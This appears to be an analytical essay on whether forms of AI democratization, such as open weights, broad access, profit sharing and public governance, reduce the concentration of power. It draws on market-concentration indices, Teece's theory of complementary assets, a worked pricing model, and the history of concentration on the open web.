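# Which Kinds of AI Democratization Reduce the Concentration of Power

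## The four meanings of AI democratization and how to test them

The democratization of artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for efforts to spread AI beyond the few companies and governments that build the most capable systems. Microsoft was using the phrase by 2016, when it set out to put AI into every application on every device. By 2023, Meta, Stability AI (the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion) and Hugging Face (a startup that hosts models for others to download) were using it too. The term covers several kinds of projects. Some of them don't affect who controls the technology, because people can benefit greatly from AI without gaining any say over the companies that own it.

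*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sorts these projects into four kinds, based mainly on how AI companies talk about democratization. Democratization of use means making it easier for many people to use AI systems. With ChatGPT's help, someone with little schooling or a weak grasp of the official language might draft a formal complaint they otherwise couldn't make. Democratization of development means making it easier for many people to build, adapt or study AI systems. In the BigScience project, which Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.

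Democratization of profits means sharing the money earned from AI beyond the firms that control it, for instance by taxing those firms and paying every resident a basic income. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, has said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Democratization of governance means spreading influence over decisions about how AI is built, released, used and taxed. Meta has experimented with representative deliberation, in which organizers choose people by lot to mirror a population, let them question experts and ask them for recommendations. Meta began with national and transnational pilots, then ran a nearly global exercise.

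The four kinds can conflict. Suppose a fair public process concludes that an AI system should stay restricted. It might decide this about a drug discovery tool, because pharmaceutical researchers would get most of the benefit and anyone else could use it to find new toxins. Respecting that decision advances the democratization of governance but sets back the democratization of development. The release of Stable Diffusion did the reverse. Stability AI let anyone download it, and the chief executive, Emad Mostaque, contrasted this with leaving the technology to "a centralized, unelected entity". Seger's *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* points out the irony that a single company had decided, on everyone's behalf, to release a system that people can easily modify to make damaging fake images of others.

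Seger and colleagues also argue that the first three kinds of democratization mean little more than wider access to AI products, to the means of building them, or to the money they bring in. Only governance concerns who decides, and they give it precedence because the other three are desirable only if the people affected want them. They suggest that a speaker who means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) similarly keeps the word "democratic" for collective decisions in which the participants are equals at some essential stage. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) is harsher, calling talk of democratizing large models an illusion because their owners lease access to them and keep control.

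This conclusion about power is too hasty, because what people can do with access is a separate question from whether they receive it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on training models across scattered machines, makes the opposite case that widespread AI capabilities, perhaps through cheap models that groups own collectively, might protect individuals and nations from losing their economic and political influence. The fourth kind, democratizing governance, does not automatically shift power, since a company can convene an assembly and ignore it. Seger and colleagues note that the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, had produced only non-binding agreements on generative AI, and that self-selected participants have a weak claim to speak for anyone else.

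### What power means

Power here means the ability to decide outcomes for other people who cannot refuse, replace or constrain whoever decides. Power is concentrated when a few actors have that ability over many people. This is close to the definition that Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom power is the chance of carrying out one's will even when others resist. Successful resistance usually means refusing, replacing or constraining whoever decides. A school that teaches well without a company's tutoring software can refuse it. A school that needs such software but could switch suppliers over the summer can replace the company. If a school can do neither, a court, a regulator or a well-drafted contract may still constrain the company. Most real cases are matters of degree, because leaving is often possible but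 expensive.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes "power to", meaning what a person is able to do, from "power over", a relation in which one party can shape another's life. AI can increase both at once. A language model may increase people's "power to" by giving them something like the professional advice they could never afford, while the company that runs it has "power over" them because it decides which requests to refuse, usually with no appeal. Lazar measures "power over" by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), scope (how much of a person's life they reach) and concentration (how many people one actor holds it over). Democratization of use increases "power to", but whether it reduces anyone's "power over" others has to be shown separately.

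Wealth is the thing people most often confuse with power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts power centralization and the unfair distribution of benefits together as one risk. The two do feed each other, since money buys lobbyists and political influence protects profits. But they come apart, and the metal gallium, which goes into some chips, shows how. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a standard result about firms that minimize their costs: if C is the cost of making one unit of a product and p the price of an input, then

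∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ,

where θ is the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a 10 percent rise in its price would add about 0.01 percent. Sellers of gallium cannot get very rich from chipmakers on those terms. China nonetheless produces about 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It put gallium exports under license in 2023 and banned them to the United States in 2024. A manufacturer that can get no gallium cannot make a chip that needs it at any price, so the revenue from the metal is a poor guide to what its supplier can decide.

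Popularity is also a poor guide to power. An app with a hundred million users gives its owner little power over any one of them if they could delete it tomorrow and lose nothing. Lazar adds that a tiny influence on each person can still be a large influence on all of them together, as when someone nudges every voter slightly in an evenly divided election.

People who study the long-term future worry about concentrated control of advanced AI because it could free the powerful from needing everyone else. Rulers and owners depend on workers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, mutiny or stall. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that if AI systems did most of that work, labor would lose its leverage, and small groups could carry out projects that once took a large workforce (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak). A developer that used its AI to speed up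 its AI research might also pull far ahead of its rivals. Such concentrated power could be very hard to undo, because strikes would do little to an automated economy and AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which one country, company or person ends up with almost all global power.

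That outcome is far from certain, and dispersing power has its own dangers. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, says power might stay distributed by default because AI capabilities could level off, or because voters and existing institutions could successfully defend their position. It also concedes that with a single developer, there would be less reason to skimp on safety and fewer people would have access to AI capable of helping with bioweapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentration nor wide diffusion as automatically safe, and says that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration should explain why the available means of correction would fail. So a measure that moves power away from the largest firms can still be a bad idea for other reasons.

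### Layers of supply and how to measure concentration

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and each stage of that chain is a layer. The first two layers, chips and the data centers that house them, are together called compute. Models are the trained systems that run on compute. Products carry the models to users through channels such as app stores, default settings, office software and cloud marketplaces, which are together called distribution. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) counts five layers because it treats training data and data tools as a separate layer. An incumbent is a firm that already holds a large share of a layer or of some resource that others need.

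The usual gauge of concentration within a layer is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With market shares in percent, the index ranges from near 0 for many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classifies any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated in merger review. Five equal firms score 2,000, which is above that threshold, and six score 1,667, which is below it.

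In an imaginary AI industry, ten model makers each have 10 percent of the market, so the model layer scores 10 × 10² = 1,000 on the concentration index. All ten rent their compute from three owners with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, so the compute layer scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is ten for models and about 2.6 for compute. A customer who dislikes one model maker has nine alternatives, while a model maker who dislikes the largest compute owner has only two, provided they have spare machines. If twenty more model makers entered and all thirty shared the market equally, the model score would fall to about 333, but the compute score would stay at 3,800.

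Akimitsu finds such a gradient in the actual industry. As of July 2026, use of the leading models scores about 1,150, cloud infrastructure 1,410, the specialized memory for AI chips 4,174, and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips score about 10,000 because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them.

The figure for models depends heavily on how the market is defined. Akimitsu computed it from traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. However the three firms divide that 88 percent, the score is at least about 2,580, which puts the model layer well over the threshold. It matters as much whether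 one counts developers or countries. In Akimitsu's data, the output of leading models scores around 500 by developer but over 5,000 by country, because the United States and China produce nearly all of them.

An index that measures one layer at a time also doesn't show when a firm operates in several. If the largest compute owner in the imaginary industry bought one of the ten model makers, neither score would change, even though the other nine would now be renting compute from a competitor or from one of two smaller owners. Frost and colleagues report that the large listed American AI companies were each active in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and have since spread to three or four.

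Even a well-drawn score is only indirect evidence of power. Economists have long warned that a market can become concentrated because efficient firms won customers, who remain free to leave. Akimitsu replies that the layers in the study are single production steps that buyers cannot work around. This is convincing for ASML's machines, which have no ready substitute, but less so for models, because customers can often switch. For models, a high or low score is weak evidence of power until someone has examined how hard it is to switch.

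### Open weights and open-source AI

A trained model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model has open weights if others can download and run them, whether or not its maker publishes the training data and code. People often call any such model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's formal definition requires more. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms usable, the maker must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The maker may withhold data it cannot share, but must describe it fully.

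Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral models can be downloaded, but they do not count as open-source AI by this standard, according to a presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025). Its examples of models that do count include OLMo and Pythia, which came from research groups.

Users depend more on the original maker when only the weights are open than when the AI is open-source. With open weights alone, a user can run a model privately and adjust it, but has to wait for the original maker to produce a successor. With open-source AI, outsiders can also learn how the model was made and start a fork, an independent continuation of the project, though they still have to find the compute to train it.

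### Four questions for any measure

Companies and governments use the word "democratization" for free chatbots, published model weights, cash payments and citizens' assemblies. Four questions help distinguish measures that shift power from those that only spread benefits.

One way to test a democratization measure is to ask what it lets people do, and which people. A chatbot account lets a person ask for things, open weights let them run and alter a model, a payment lets them buy something, and a binding vote lets them decide. The measure may also reach fewer people than its announcement implies. For example, anyone may download a very large model, but it is most useful to organizations with engineers and machines.

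One test is whether the provider can take back what it has given. A company can close an account, raise a price or swap one model for another overnight, but it cannot delete released weights from every computer that holds a copy. Meta restricted the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and others it vetted case by case, but someone leaked them within about a week, and they have circulated since. A company can still decline to release future versions. A legal right is harder for a company to withdraw, though a legislature can repeal it.

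Does using the new capacity still require the incumbent's compute or distribution? A small model on a laptop may need neither, but a large one may need a rented data center, and an independent app may reach its users only through an incumbent's store. Stead and Hobbs describe one route to extreme concentration in which a developer makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all the economic benefit because of how the market is structured.

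Does the measure help people refuse, replace or constrain the incumbent? The other three questions mostly explain the answer. Good evidence would be customers who left, an incumbent that improved its terms because customers could leave, or a public body that overruled a company and enforced its ruling. Higher incomes and faster work are worth having, but they are evidence of greater welfare, not of less concentrated power. The answer can also differ between layers. For example, access to a model's weights may free a bank from its model supplier but leave it more dependent on the company that rents it computers.

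## Why opening one layer can strengthen the owners of the next

When one stage of an industry becomes free, buyers have more to spend on whatever they must still pay for. If only one company sells it, that company can collect much of the benefit. Economists worked this out decades before language models, partly by asking why inventors often fail to get rich from their inventions.

### Who profits from an invention that is easy to copy

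The economist David Teece published an influential answer in a 1986 paper. The revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, begins with the point that know-how earns nothing by itself. Someone has to manufacture the product, sell it and keep it working. This takes factories, sales networks and repair shops, which Teece calls "complementary assets", and an inventor may own none of them.

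Inventions differ in how easily others can copy them. Protection is tight for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup, which the company can keep secret, and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use after reading about it. Teece considers tight protection the exception, because competitors can often design around a patent at modest cost.

Complementary assets, such as production and distribution, matter little while an industry is still trying out basic designs. They become decisive once one design wins, because competitors then make roughly the same thing and compete on price. An inventor can still do well if these assets are generic. For example, a running-shoe factory can make almost anyone's shoes, so the inventor of a new shoe can hire one on ordinary terms. Specialized assets are harder to get, because whoever builds one for a particular invention loses the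 investment if the invention fails. Few people take that risk, so the existing assets stay scarce, and their owners can bargain with the inventor and every imitator at once. Teece concludes that incumbents could take all the profit where copying is easy and they have a complete monopoly over the specialized assets.

The British company EMI came close to this fate. It invented the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body, and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and a company called Technicare already sold medical equipment, had good reputations for service and could copy the scanner's essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to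 turn to a rescuer. Competition may not fully explain the collapse, because in 1977 the US government began to require approval for such expensive purchases, which shrank the market for every manufacturer.

A company that publishes a model's weights chooses to protect its technology only loosely. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, argues that when everyone can use an open-source AI technique, the advantage lies in complements such as good training data and a distinctive product. Teece adds that the scarce asset can change over time. For example, a faster generation of mobile networks may raise video providers' profits while the network operators pay to build it.

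This theory is about profit rather than power, but the two are connected here because an asset's owner can demand a large share of the profit only if the others need the asset and cannot replace it.

### Making a complement cheap on purpose

In Teece's account, imitation usually happens to an inventor, but a company can also deliberately encourage it in a neighboring layer. The programmer Joel Spolsky made this strategy famous in his 2002 blog post *Strategy Letter V*, although *Laws of Tech* points out that Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian had already discussed it at length in *Information Rules* (1999). Cheap flights to Miami raise demand for hotel rooms there, so hotels can charge more. Similarly, a company gains when competition among the makers of its complements lowers their prices, and Spolsky advises companies to bring this about.

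IBM built its personal computer from off-the-shelf parts and published the details of how they fitted together, so that many firms would sell cheap memory cards and disk drives for it. Microsoft supplied the operating system and made sure that IBM's license was not exclusive, so it could sell the same system to the hundreds of manufacturers who used IBM's documentation to help them clone the PC. PCs became cheap and nearly interchangeable. Buyers could easily switch between PC makers, but every clone they bought increased the demand for Microsoft's operating system.

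Spolsky thinks the same motive explains why large companies pay programmers to write open-source software. IBM was becoming a consulting company by 2002, and customers who spend less on software have more to spend on consultants. The strategy can also go wrong. Sun Microsystems made its money from hardware, but it promoted Java, which made Sun's machines easier to replace by letting one program run on many kinds of machines. Spolsky concedes that Netscape's managers may have opened their browser's code without any strategy. A company's financial interest in openness therefore doesn't prove that it has a plan or that the plan will work.

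### A worked example

Suppose that each use of an AI system takes one unit of a model and one unit of compute. One monopolist sells the model at price m, another sells the compute at price c, and neither has any costs. Users buy

Q = 100 − m − c

units. The compute owner's profit is c × (100 − m − c), which is largest when

c = (100 − m) / 2.

The model maker faces the same problem with the roles reversed, and the only prices that neither firm wants to change are 33.3 each. Users pay a combined price of 66.7 and buy 33.3 units, so each firm earns 33.3 × 33.3 = 1,111. The users' surplus, meaning the most they would have paid minus what they did pay, is Q²/2, or 556.

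If the model becomes free, m falls to zero. The compute owner then charges 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500, and the users' surplus rises to 1,250. If several firms also compete to sell identical compute, its price falls to its cost, which is zero here. Users then buy 100 units, and their surplus rises to 5,000.

| | Total price | Units sold | Model maker's profit | Compute profit | Users' surplus |
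|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monopolists | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 556 |
| Free model, one compute owner | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Free model, competing compute owners | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

The free model makes users much better off, but they are no more able to replace the compute owner than before, and the compute owner's profit has more than doubled. A merger would have had the same effect on users, because a single company that owned both monopolies would also charge 50 in total and earn 2,500.

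The example also shows why a compute owner might pay for openness. The owner gains 1,389 when the model becomes free, while the model maker loses only 1,111. The owner could compensate the model maker in full, or spend the same sum building a free alternative, and still profit.

Teece (2018) doubts that this kind of pricing problem matters much in practice, because markets rarely stay stable long enough for firms to find the right prices. That is a fair objection to the figure of 33.3, but the main result doesn't depend on that figure. For any model price m, the most the compute owner can earn is (100 − m)²/4, which rises as m falls. This maximum is 2,025 at a model price of 10 and 2,500 at a price of zero.

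The example leaves out several things that could change the outcome. A profit of 2,500 would attract competitors. If a newcomer could supply compute at a cost of 20 per unit, the incumbent could charge no more than 20, and it would sell 80 units and earn 1,600 while the users' surplus rose to 3,200. Running a model also takes chips and electricity, so using a free model still costs money, and competition can only push the price of compute down to what it costs to provide. In the last row of the table nobody earns anything, so the 5,000 may not last unless governments, donors or customers pay for the next model. Finally, the example measures profit, which is a poor guide to power, as the case of gallium showed.

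### Open models and the closed resources around them

*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) comes to a similar conclusion about AI by examining the models, data, labor, software frameworks and computing power that go into it. It finds that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power. An earlier version of the paper, *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023), explains that this is because publishing a model does not give others the resources to build another from scratch or to run a large one at scale, and almost all the organizations that can afford those resources are companies.

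They also make a stronger claim, that companies use openness to entrench their dominance. A company that sponsors an open project can set technical standards that others follow and benefit from volunteers' work. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PyTorch, a free toolkit for building models, whose owners can influence the designs and benchmarks that other researchers use by default. Profit figures wouldn't show this influence. But a company can benefit from openness and still have less power than it would if everyone had kept their models closed, so the stronger claim needs evidence about what would have happened without openness.

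*AI and the Commons* (2024), a reply from Open Future, which promotes shared digital resources, accepts much of the criticism but argues that openness can both challenge and enable the concentration of power. It recommends keeping openness and adding public computing infrastructure. In the worked example, that would mean moving from the second row of the table toward the third.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's framework to AI. They argue that patents protect AI models poorly and that secrets get out as engineers change jobs. They nonetheless expect a few firms to dominate the model layer because those firms control complementary assets. These assets include the computers needed to train models and serve them to many users, private training data, and feedback from users. They also include safety procedures that satisfy regulators and influence over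 the design of the benchmarks that rank models.

Azoulay and colleagues find only a weak historical link between open technology and competition. For example, patents on formulations of synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market. They also treat the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model as a natural experiment. By the end of 2023, 30 percent of the new language models from startups and academic groups were derived from LLaMA, but closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept spreading. The leak clearly made it easier to build models without dislodging the leaders. This evidence can't show whether the leaders charged less because of the leak.

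They think the best hope for open models is a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken competitors or improve its other products, much as Google did with Android. But they warn that newcomers would still lack the complementary assets, and that the giant could stop giving its models away.

Stock prices roughly show where investors expect profits to go. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two releases by Chinese companies. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent. DeepSeek had also reported very low training costs, and investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. That is why the fall seems to contradict the worked example, in which a free model enriches the seller of compute. Over the next eighteen months, the use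 of open models rose sharply, the use of closed models also grew, and demand for AI chips did not decline.

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, promising to publish its weights, the largest losses in Taboga's comparison fell on other Chinese model makers. Zhipu AI lost 35 percent and MiniMax 17 percent. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also own cloud services and other products, lost about 1 percent each. Other news moved prices in both periods, including a renewed conflict between the United States and Iran, so Taboga does not treat the figures as effects of the releases. The figures are still consistent with the view that open models move profits between layers instead of eliminating them. Moonshot itself soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the complementary assets to serve everyone who wanted one.

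### Why a company might open its model

In recent economic models, a company chooses how open to be as well as what prices to charge. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an incumbent that supplies an AI model to a customer, who adapts it for an application. A competing model arrives later. The more the incumbent discloses, the easier it is for the customer to adapt the incumbent's model, but also to switch to the competitor's. The customer also gains experience with the incumbent's model, only some of which would be useful with another model.

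The incumbent's best strategy depends on how much this experience matters. If it matters little, the incumbent opens its model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. If it matters more, the incumbent keeps the fee high but discloses less to make leaving harder (Defend). If it matters a great deal, the incumbent lowers its fee and discloses more again, though not everything, because heavy use now will tie the customer to it later (Dominate). A company may therefore open its model because it expects to lose its customers or because it is confident of keeping them.

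Their model also has an "openness trap", which can arise when a law forces a dominant incumbent to be fully open. The incumbent can no longer hold on to the customer, so it stops offering the low fee. The customer then invests less in adapting the model, and the loss can exceed the later benefit of an easier switch. The customer does leave in this scenario, so the incumbent's hold can also weaken while welfare falls. The trap can disappear if the customer can take its experience to another model.

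Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, use data on models hosted by Hugging Face to estimate companies' motives for openness. They find that its immediate benefits cover less than half its immediate costs, and infer that companies expect to profit later, when outside developers' work improves the next generation of models and attracts more users. This inference assumes that companies choose openness rationally, because the method attributes whatever current gains can't explain to future ones. Jamison and Yu also describe a theoretical model by Leisten (2025) that formalizes Spolsky's strategy by showing that giving an AI model away can be profitable if complementary services such as hosting are profitable enough.

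The same logic applies when compute gets cheaper but models stay closed. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) studies one model provider that serves two competing application companies. As compute costs fall, consumers and the provider gain, but the application companies' profits may shrink. Subsidized or cheaper compute can therefore strengthen a model maker that customers cannot replace.

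### How free models can weaken incumbents

Defenders of open models reply that a free alternative limits prices even for people who never use it. The worked example supports this. Suppose a slightly worse free model appears and users will pay at most 10 more for the closed one. The closed model's price falls from 33.3 to 10, and its maker's profit falls from 1,111 to 450. The compute owner raises its price to 45, but the total users pay still falls from 66.7 to 55.

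Taboga reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that R1 produced, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview. Because anyone could host R1, the cost of renting chips limited what any seller could charge for it. A closed model maker can still charge extra for better quality or service, but it now has less freedom to set prices.

Free weights also let newcomers start from a working model. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The count shows that many people can now adapt a capable model, but not how many of the derivatives have users.

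The remaining argument is that a customer who could plausibly switch to an open model may get better terms from its present supplier without switching. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations published a letter arguing that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. Cloud companies also have a simpler reason to sign, since they rent out the computers that many open models run on.

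Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, found that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4 percent of the money, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Both sides could cite this figure, because users may be getting a lot of work done cheaply, but they may also be paying someone else for what the open models need.

The defenders are right that closed model makers lose power over customers when a good free substitute exists and switching is practical. But if everyone who switches still depends on the same few owners of another layer, power in the supply chain as a whole remains concentrated, as the critics argue.

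### Conditions that make openness favor incumbents

Openness is more likely to favor incumbents when few independent firms supply the complement and others can't quickly add capacity. That complement may be several layers away from the opened one. In Akimitsu's figures, for example, advanced chip packaging is far more concentrated than cloud infrastructure. If cloud companies compete, they can't keep all the extra spending that free models bring them, and much of it may pass to the suppliers of components that every cloud company needs.

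High switching costs similarly protect an incumbent, even from a free competitor. Spolsky observed that leaving Microsoft Office was expensive even when the alternative was free. If switching to an equally good free model costs a customer the equivalent of 15 per unit of use, the incumbent can charge almost 15 before the customer has a reason to leave. For AI, switching costs include retesting applications, retraining staff and losing what they have learned about a particular model's failings.

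Released weights do less to reduce users' dependence on developers if much better models appear every few months, because users who want to keep up must wait for someone to release another. Azoulay and colleagues note that even if Meta published its current models, it would still decide how to train future ones because it controls its computing equipment. Obsolescence matters less for tasks that an older model already does well enough, such as sorting a company's invoices.

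The supply of new open models is fragile when it depends on one funder. Meta made Llama's weights widely available through 2025, but Xu and colleagues point out that it introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. A study by Habibi (2025), summarized by Jamison and Yu, suggests that companies may have less reason to release their models as they approach the frontier, where an open alternative would constrain the leaders most. An open project is safer if it has several funders who don't all profit from the same complement.

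## The web: open protocols and concentrated services

The web has been open for more than thirty years, so it offers a long record of who gains power when anyone can use a technology. Its inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, wanted any page to be able to link to any other, and one of the first pages online read, "There is no top to the Web." The rules for requesting a page (HTTP) and the language for writing one (HTML) were public, so anyone could publish a page, link to someone else's or write a browser. On closed online services such as AOL, the company chose what subscribers saw.

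The political scientist Matthew Hindman, in *The Internet Trap* (2018), thinks the web failed badly at its original goal, because its audience gathered around a few companies. Open publishing gave readers millions of pages to choose from, so their attention became scarce and they needed someone to rank the pages. The web had no built-in way to recognize a visitor, so each site kept its own accounts, and the companies with the most accounts could offer their logins to other sites. Those companies also learned more about what people did online, which made their advertising space more valuable. Delivering pages quickly required data centers and cables. Ranking systems, accounts, user data and this infrastructure are complementary assets in Teece's sense. Nobody had opened them along with the protocols, and demand for them rose as the web grew.

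### Why a few pages collect most of the links

In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), the physicists Barabási and Albert studied a map of 325,729 web pages. The number of pages with k incoming links fell roughly in proportion to 1/k^2.1, so pages with ten times as many links were about 126 times rarer. This decline is still slow enough for some pages to have an enormous number of links. If people had placed links at random, a page with hundreds of them would almost never occur.

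Barabási and Albert explain the hubs by preferential attachment, the tendency of new links to go to pages that already have many. In their model, the probability that a new link goes to page i is that page's share of all existing links:

Π(i) = kᵢ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

If three pages have 6, 3 and 1 links, their chances of getting the next one are 60, 30 and 10 percent. The network also grows, with each new page bringing m links of its own. A page that joined at step tᵢ then has, on average,

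k = m × √(t / tᵢ)

links at step t. Suppose every page brings five links. By the time the network has 10,000 pages, the 100th page to join has about 50 links, counting its own five, and the 2,500th has about 10. Nobody has to cheat or buy up competitors for this to happen. People only have to link to pages they have already heard of.

Barabási and Albert tested whether the model needed both ingredients by removing them one at a time. When new pages linked to all existing pages with equal probability, the large hubs disappeared. When the number of pages stayed fixed, every page eventually became connected to every other.

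The model fits the pattern of links, but that is weak evidence that preferential attachment caused it. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that researchers often treat this kind of distribution as proof of preferential attachment, although networks with the same distribution can differ greatly in other ways. Barabási and Albert had no data on how individual pages gained links over time. Their model also gives the oldest pages a permanent lead, but Google overtook older search engines. So preferential attachment helps explain why the web has hubs, but it predicts poorly which sites will become hubs.

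Ranking can strengthen the effect. Google's original method favored pages with many links pointing to them. Those pages got more readers, some of whom had their own pages and linked to what they had found.

### Small advantages that compound

Links bring visitors once, but a company also needs them to come back. Hindman's main example is an experiment from early 2000, when Google tested whether people wanted more than ten results per search by showing some users 20, 25 or 30. A month later, the people who saw 30 results were making over a fifth fewer searches, and Google had lost tens of thousands of users. Google eventually traced the loss to a delay, as 10 results took 0.4 seconds on average and 25 took 0.9. When the experiment ended, the users who had been given the slower version did not immediately return to their old search habits.

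Hindman compares a site's ability to attract and keep visitors to compound interest. If one site's audience grows 1 percent faster than another's every week, it will be 68 percent larger after a year and about thirteen times as large after five. No site can keep this up forever, since it eventually runs out of new people to attract, but by then its competitors may have gone out of business.

The gap grows faster because large sites earn more from each visitor than small ones, and they can spend that money on speed, design and personalization, which bring in more visitors. Google spent billions of dollars on data centers, fiber-optic cables, a browser and a phone operating system. The experiment supports only part of this account. It shows that delay drove people away from Google, but not how many of them a faster competitor would have gained.

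Small sites can also pay for faster delivery than they could afford to build themselves. Content delivery networks store copies of pages on computers around the world, close to readers. Cloudflare, one of the largest, says in its *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* that more than 10 percent of all websites connect through it. Its service helps small sites compete with much larger ones on speed, but it also gives Cloudflare the power to slow or stop their traffic. The figure covers only Cloudflare, so it doesn't show how concentrated content delivery is as a whole.

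### How concentrated the web's main services are

Google's share of search has hardly moved since 2010. MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), using data from the analytics firm StatCounter, puts its yearly average between 89.8 and 92.6 percent throughout. In the United States, the share fell from 88.6 percent in 2023 to 85.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026. StatCounter counts the visits search engines send to other sites, so it misses the questions people now put to chatbots. It also misses searches that end without a click, in which even the top-ranked publisher gets no visitor. These made up 68 percent of American Google searches in early 2026, according to Colorlib (2026).

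Google's power over people who search is weaker than its market share suggests, because they can switch for free by typing in another search engine's address. Many never do, partly because Google pays to be the default in other companies' browsers, an arrangement central to the US antitrust case against it. Its power over websites is greater, because a shop that dislikes how Google ranks it cannot move its customers to Bing.

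Online advertising was concentrated almost from the start. Hindman reports that the ten largest digital firms have taken about three-quarters of the revenue since at least the mid-1990s. The division among them changed, and by mid-2016 Google and Facebook together had more than 73 percent of digital advertising in the United States. Amazon has since become a large seller too. Colorlib puts 2025 advertising revenue at $294.7 billion for Google, $196 billion for Facebook's owner Meta and $69 billion for Amazon, though these totals are not market shares.

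TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) gives Google's Chrome browser 68.6 percent of human web traffic, against 17.8 percent for Apple's Safari and 6.9 percent for Microsoft's Edge. Mozilla's Firefox has 3.7 percent, according to TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). There are even fewer browser engines, the software that turns code into a visible page, than browsers. Edge now runs on the engine that Google leads, and Chrome and Edge together account for 75.5 percent of traffic. This figure somewhat overstates the reach of Google's engine, since Chrome on iPhones generally uses Apple's.

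Email is a harder test of openness, because anyone can still run a mail server and exchange messages with everybody else. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) tracked who received mail for 93,538 popular domains (internet names such as example.com) between June 2017 and June 2021. Google's share rose from 26.2 to 28.5 percent and Microsoft's from 7.9 to 10.8 percent, while the share of domains running their own servers fell from 11.7 to 7.9 percent. More than a quarter of the domains that gave up their own servers switched to Google or Microsoft.

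*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found that 22.4 percent of popular domains ran their own mail servers in July 2026, down from 44.6 percent in 2016. These figures don't continue the earlier series because the methods differ. Berezin identifies each provider from the server names that domains publish, whereas Liu and colleagues also checked how the servers identified themselves when contacted. Liu and colleagues' method was right at least 97 percent of the time, while names alone were right for only 40 percent of one sample of obscure domains. An outsourced server can carry its customer's name, so Berezin probably counted some outsourced mail as self-hosted. Both studies still find that self-hosting is declining.

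The table turns the latest shares into rough scores on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, on which anything above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

| Service | Coverage | Leading shares | Approximate HHI | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | World, January to September 2026 | Google 90.4%, Bing 4.9% | 8,200 | MPG ONE |
| Browsers | World, July to September 2026 | Chrome 68.6%, Safari 17.8% | 5,100 | TechnologyChecker |
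| Online advertising | United States, mid-2016 | Google and Facebook over 73% together | At least 2,660 | Hindman |
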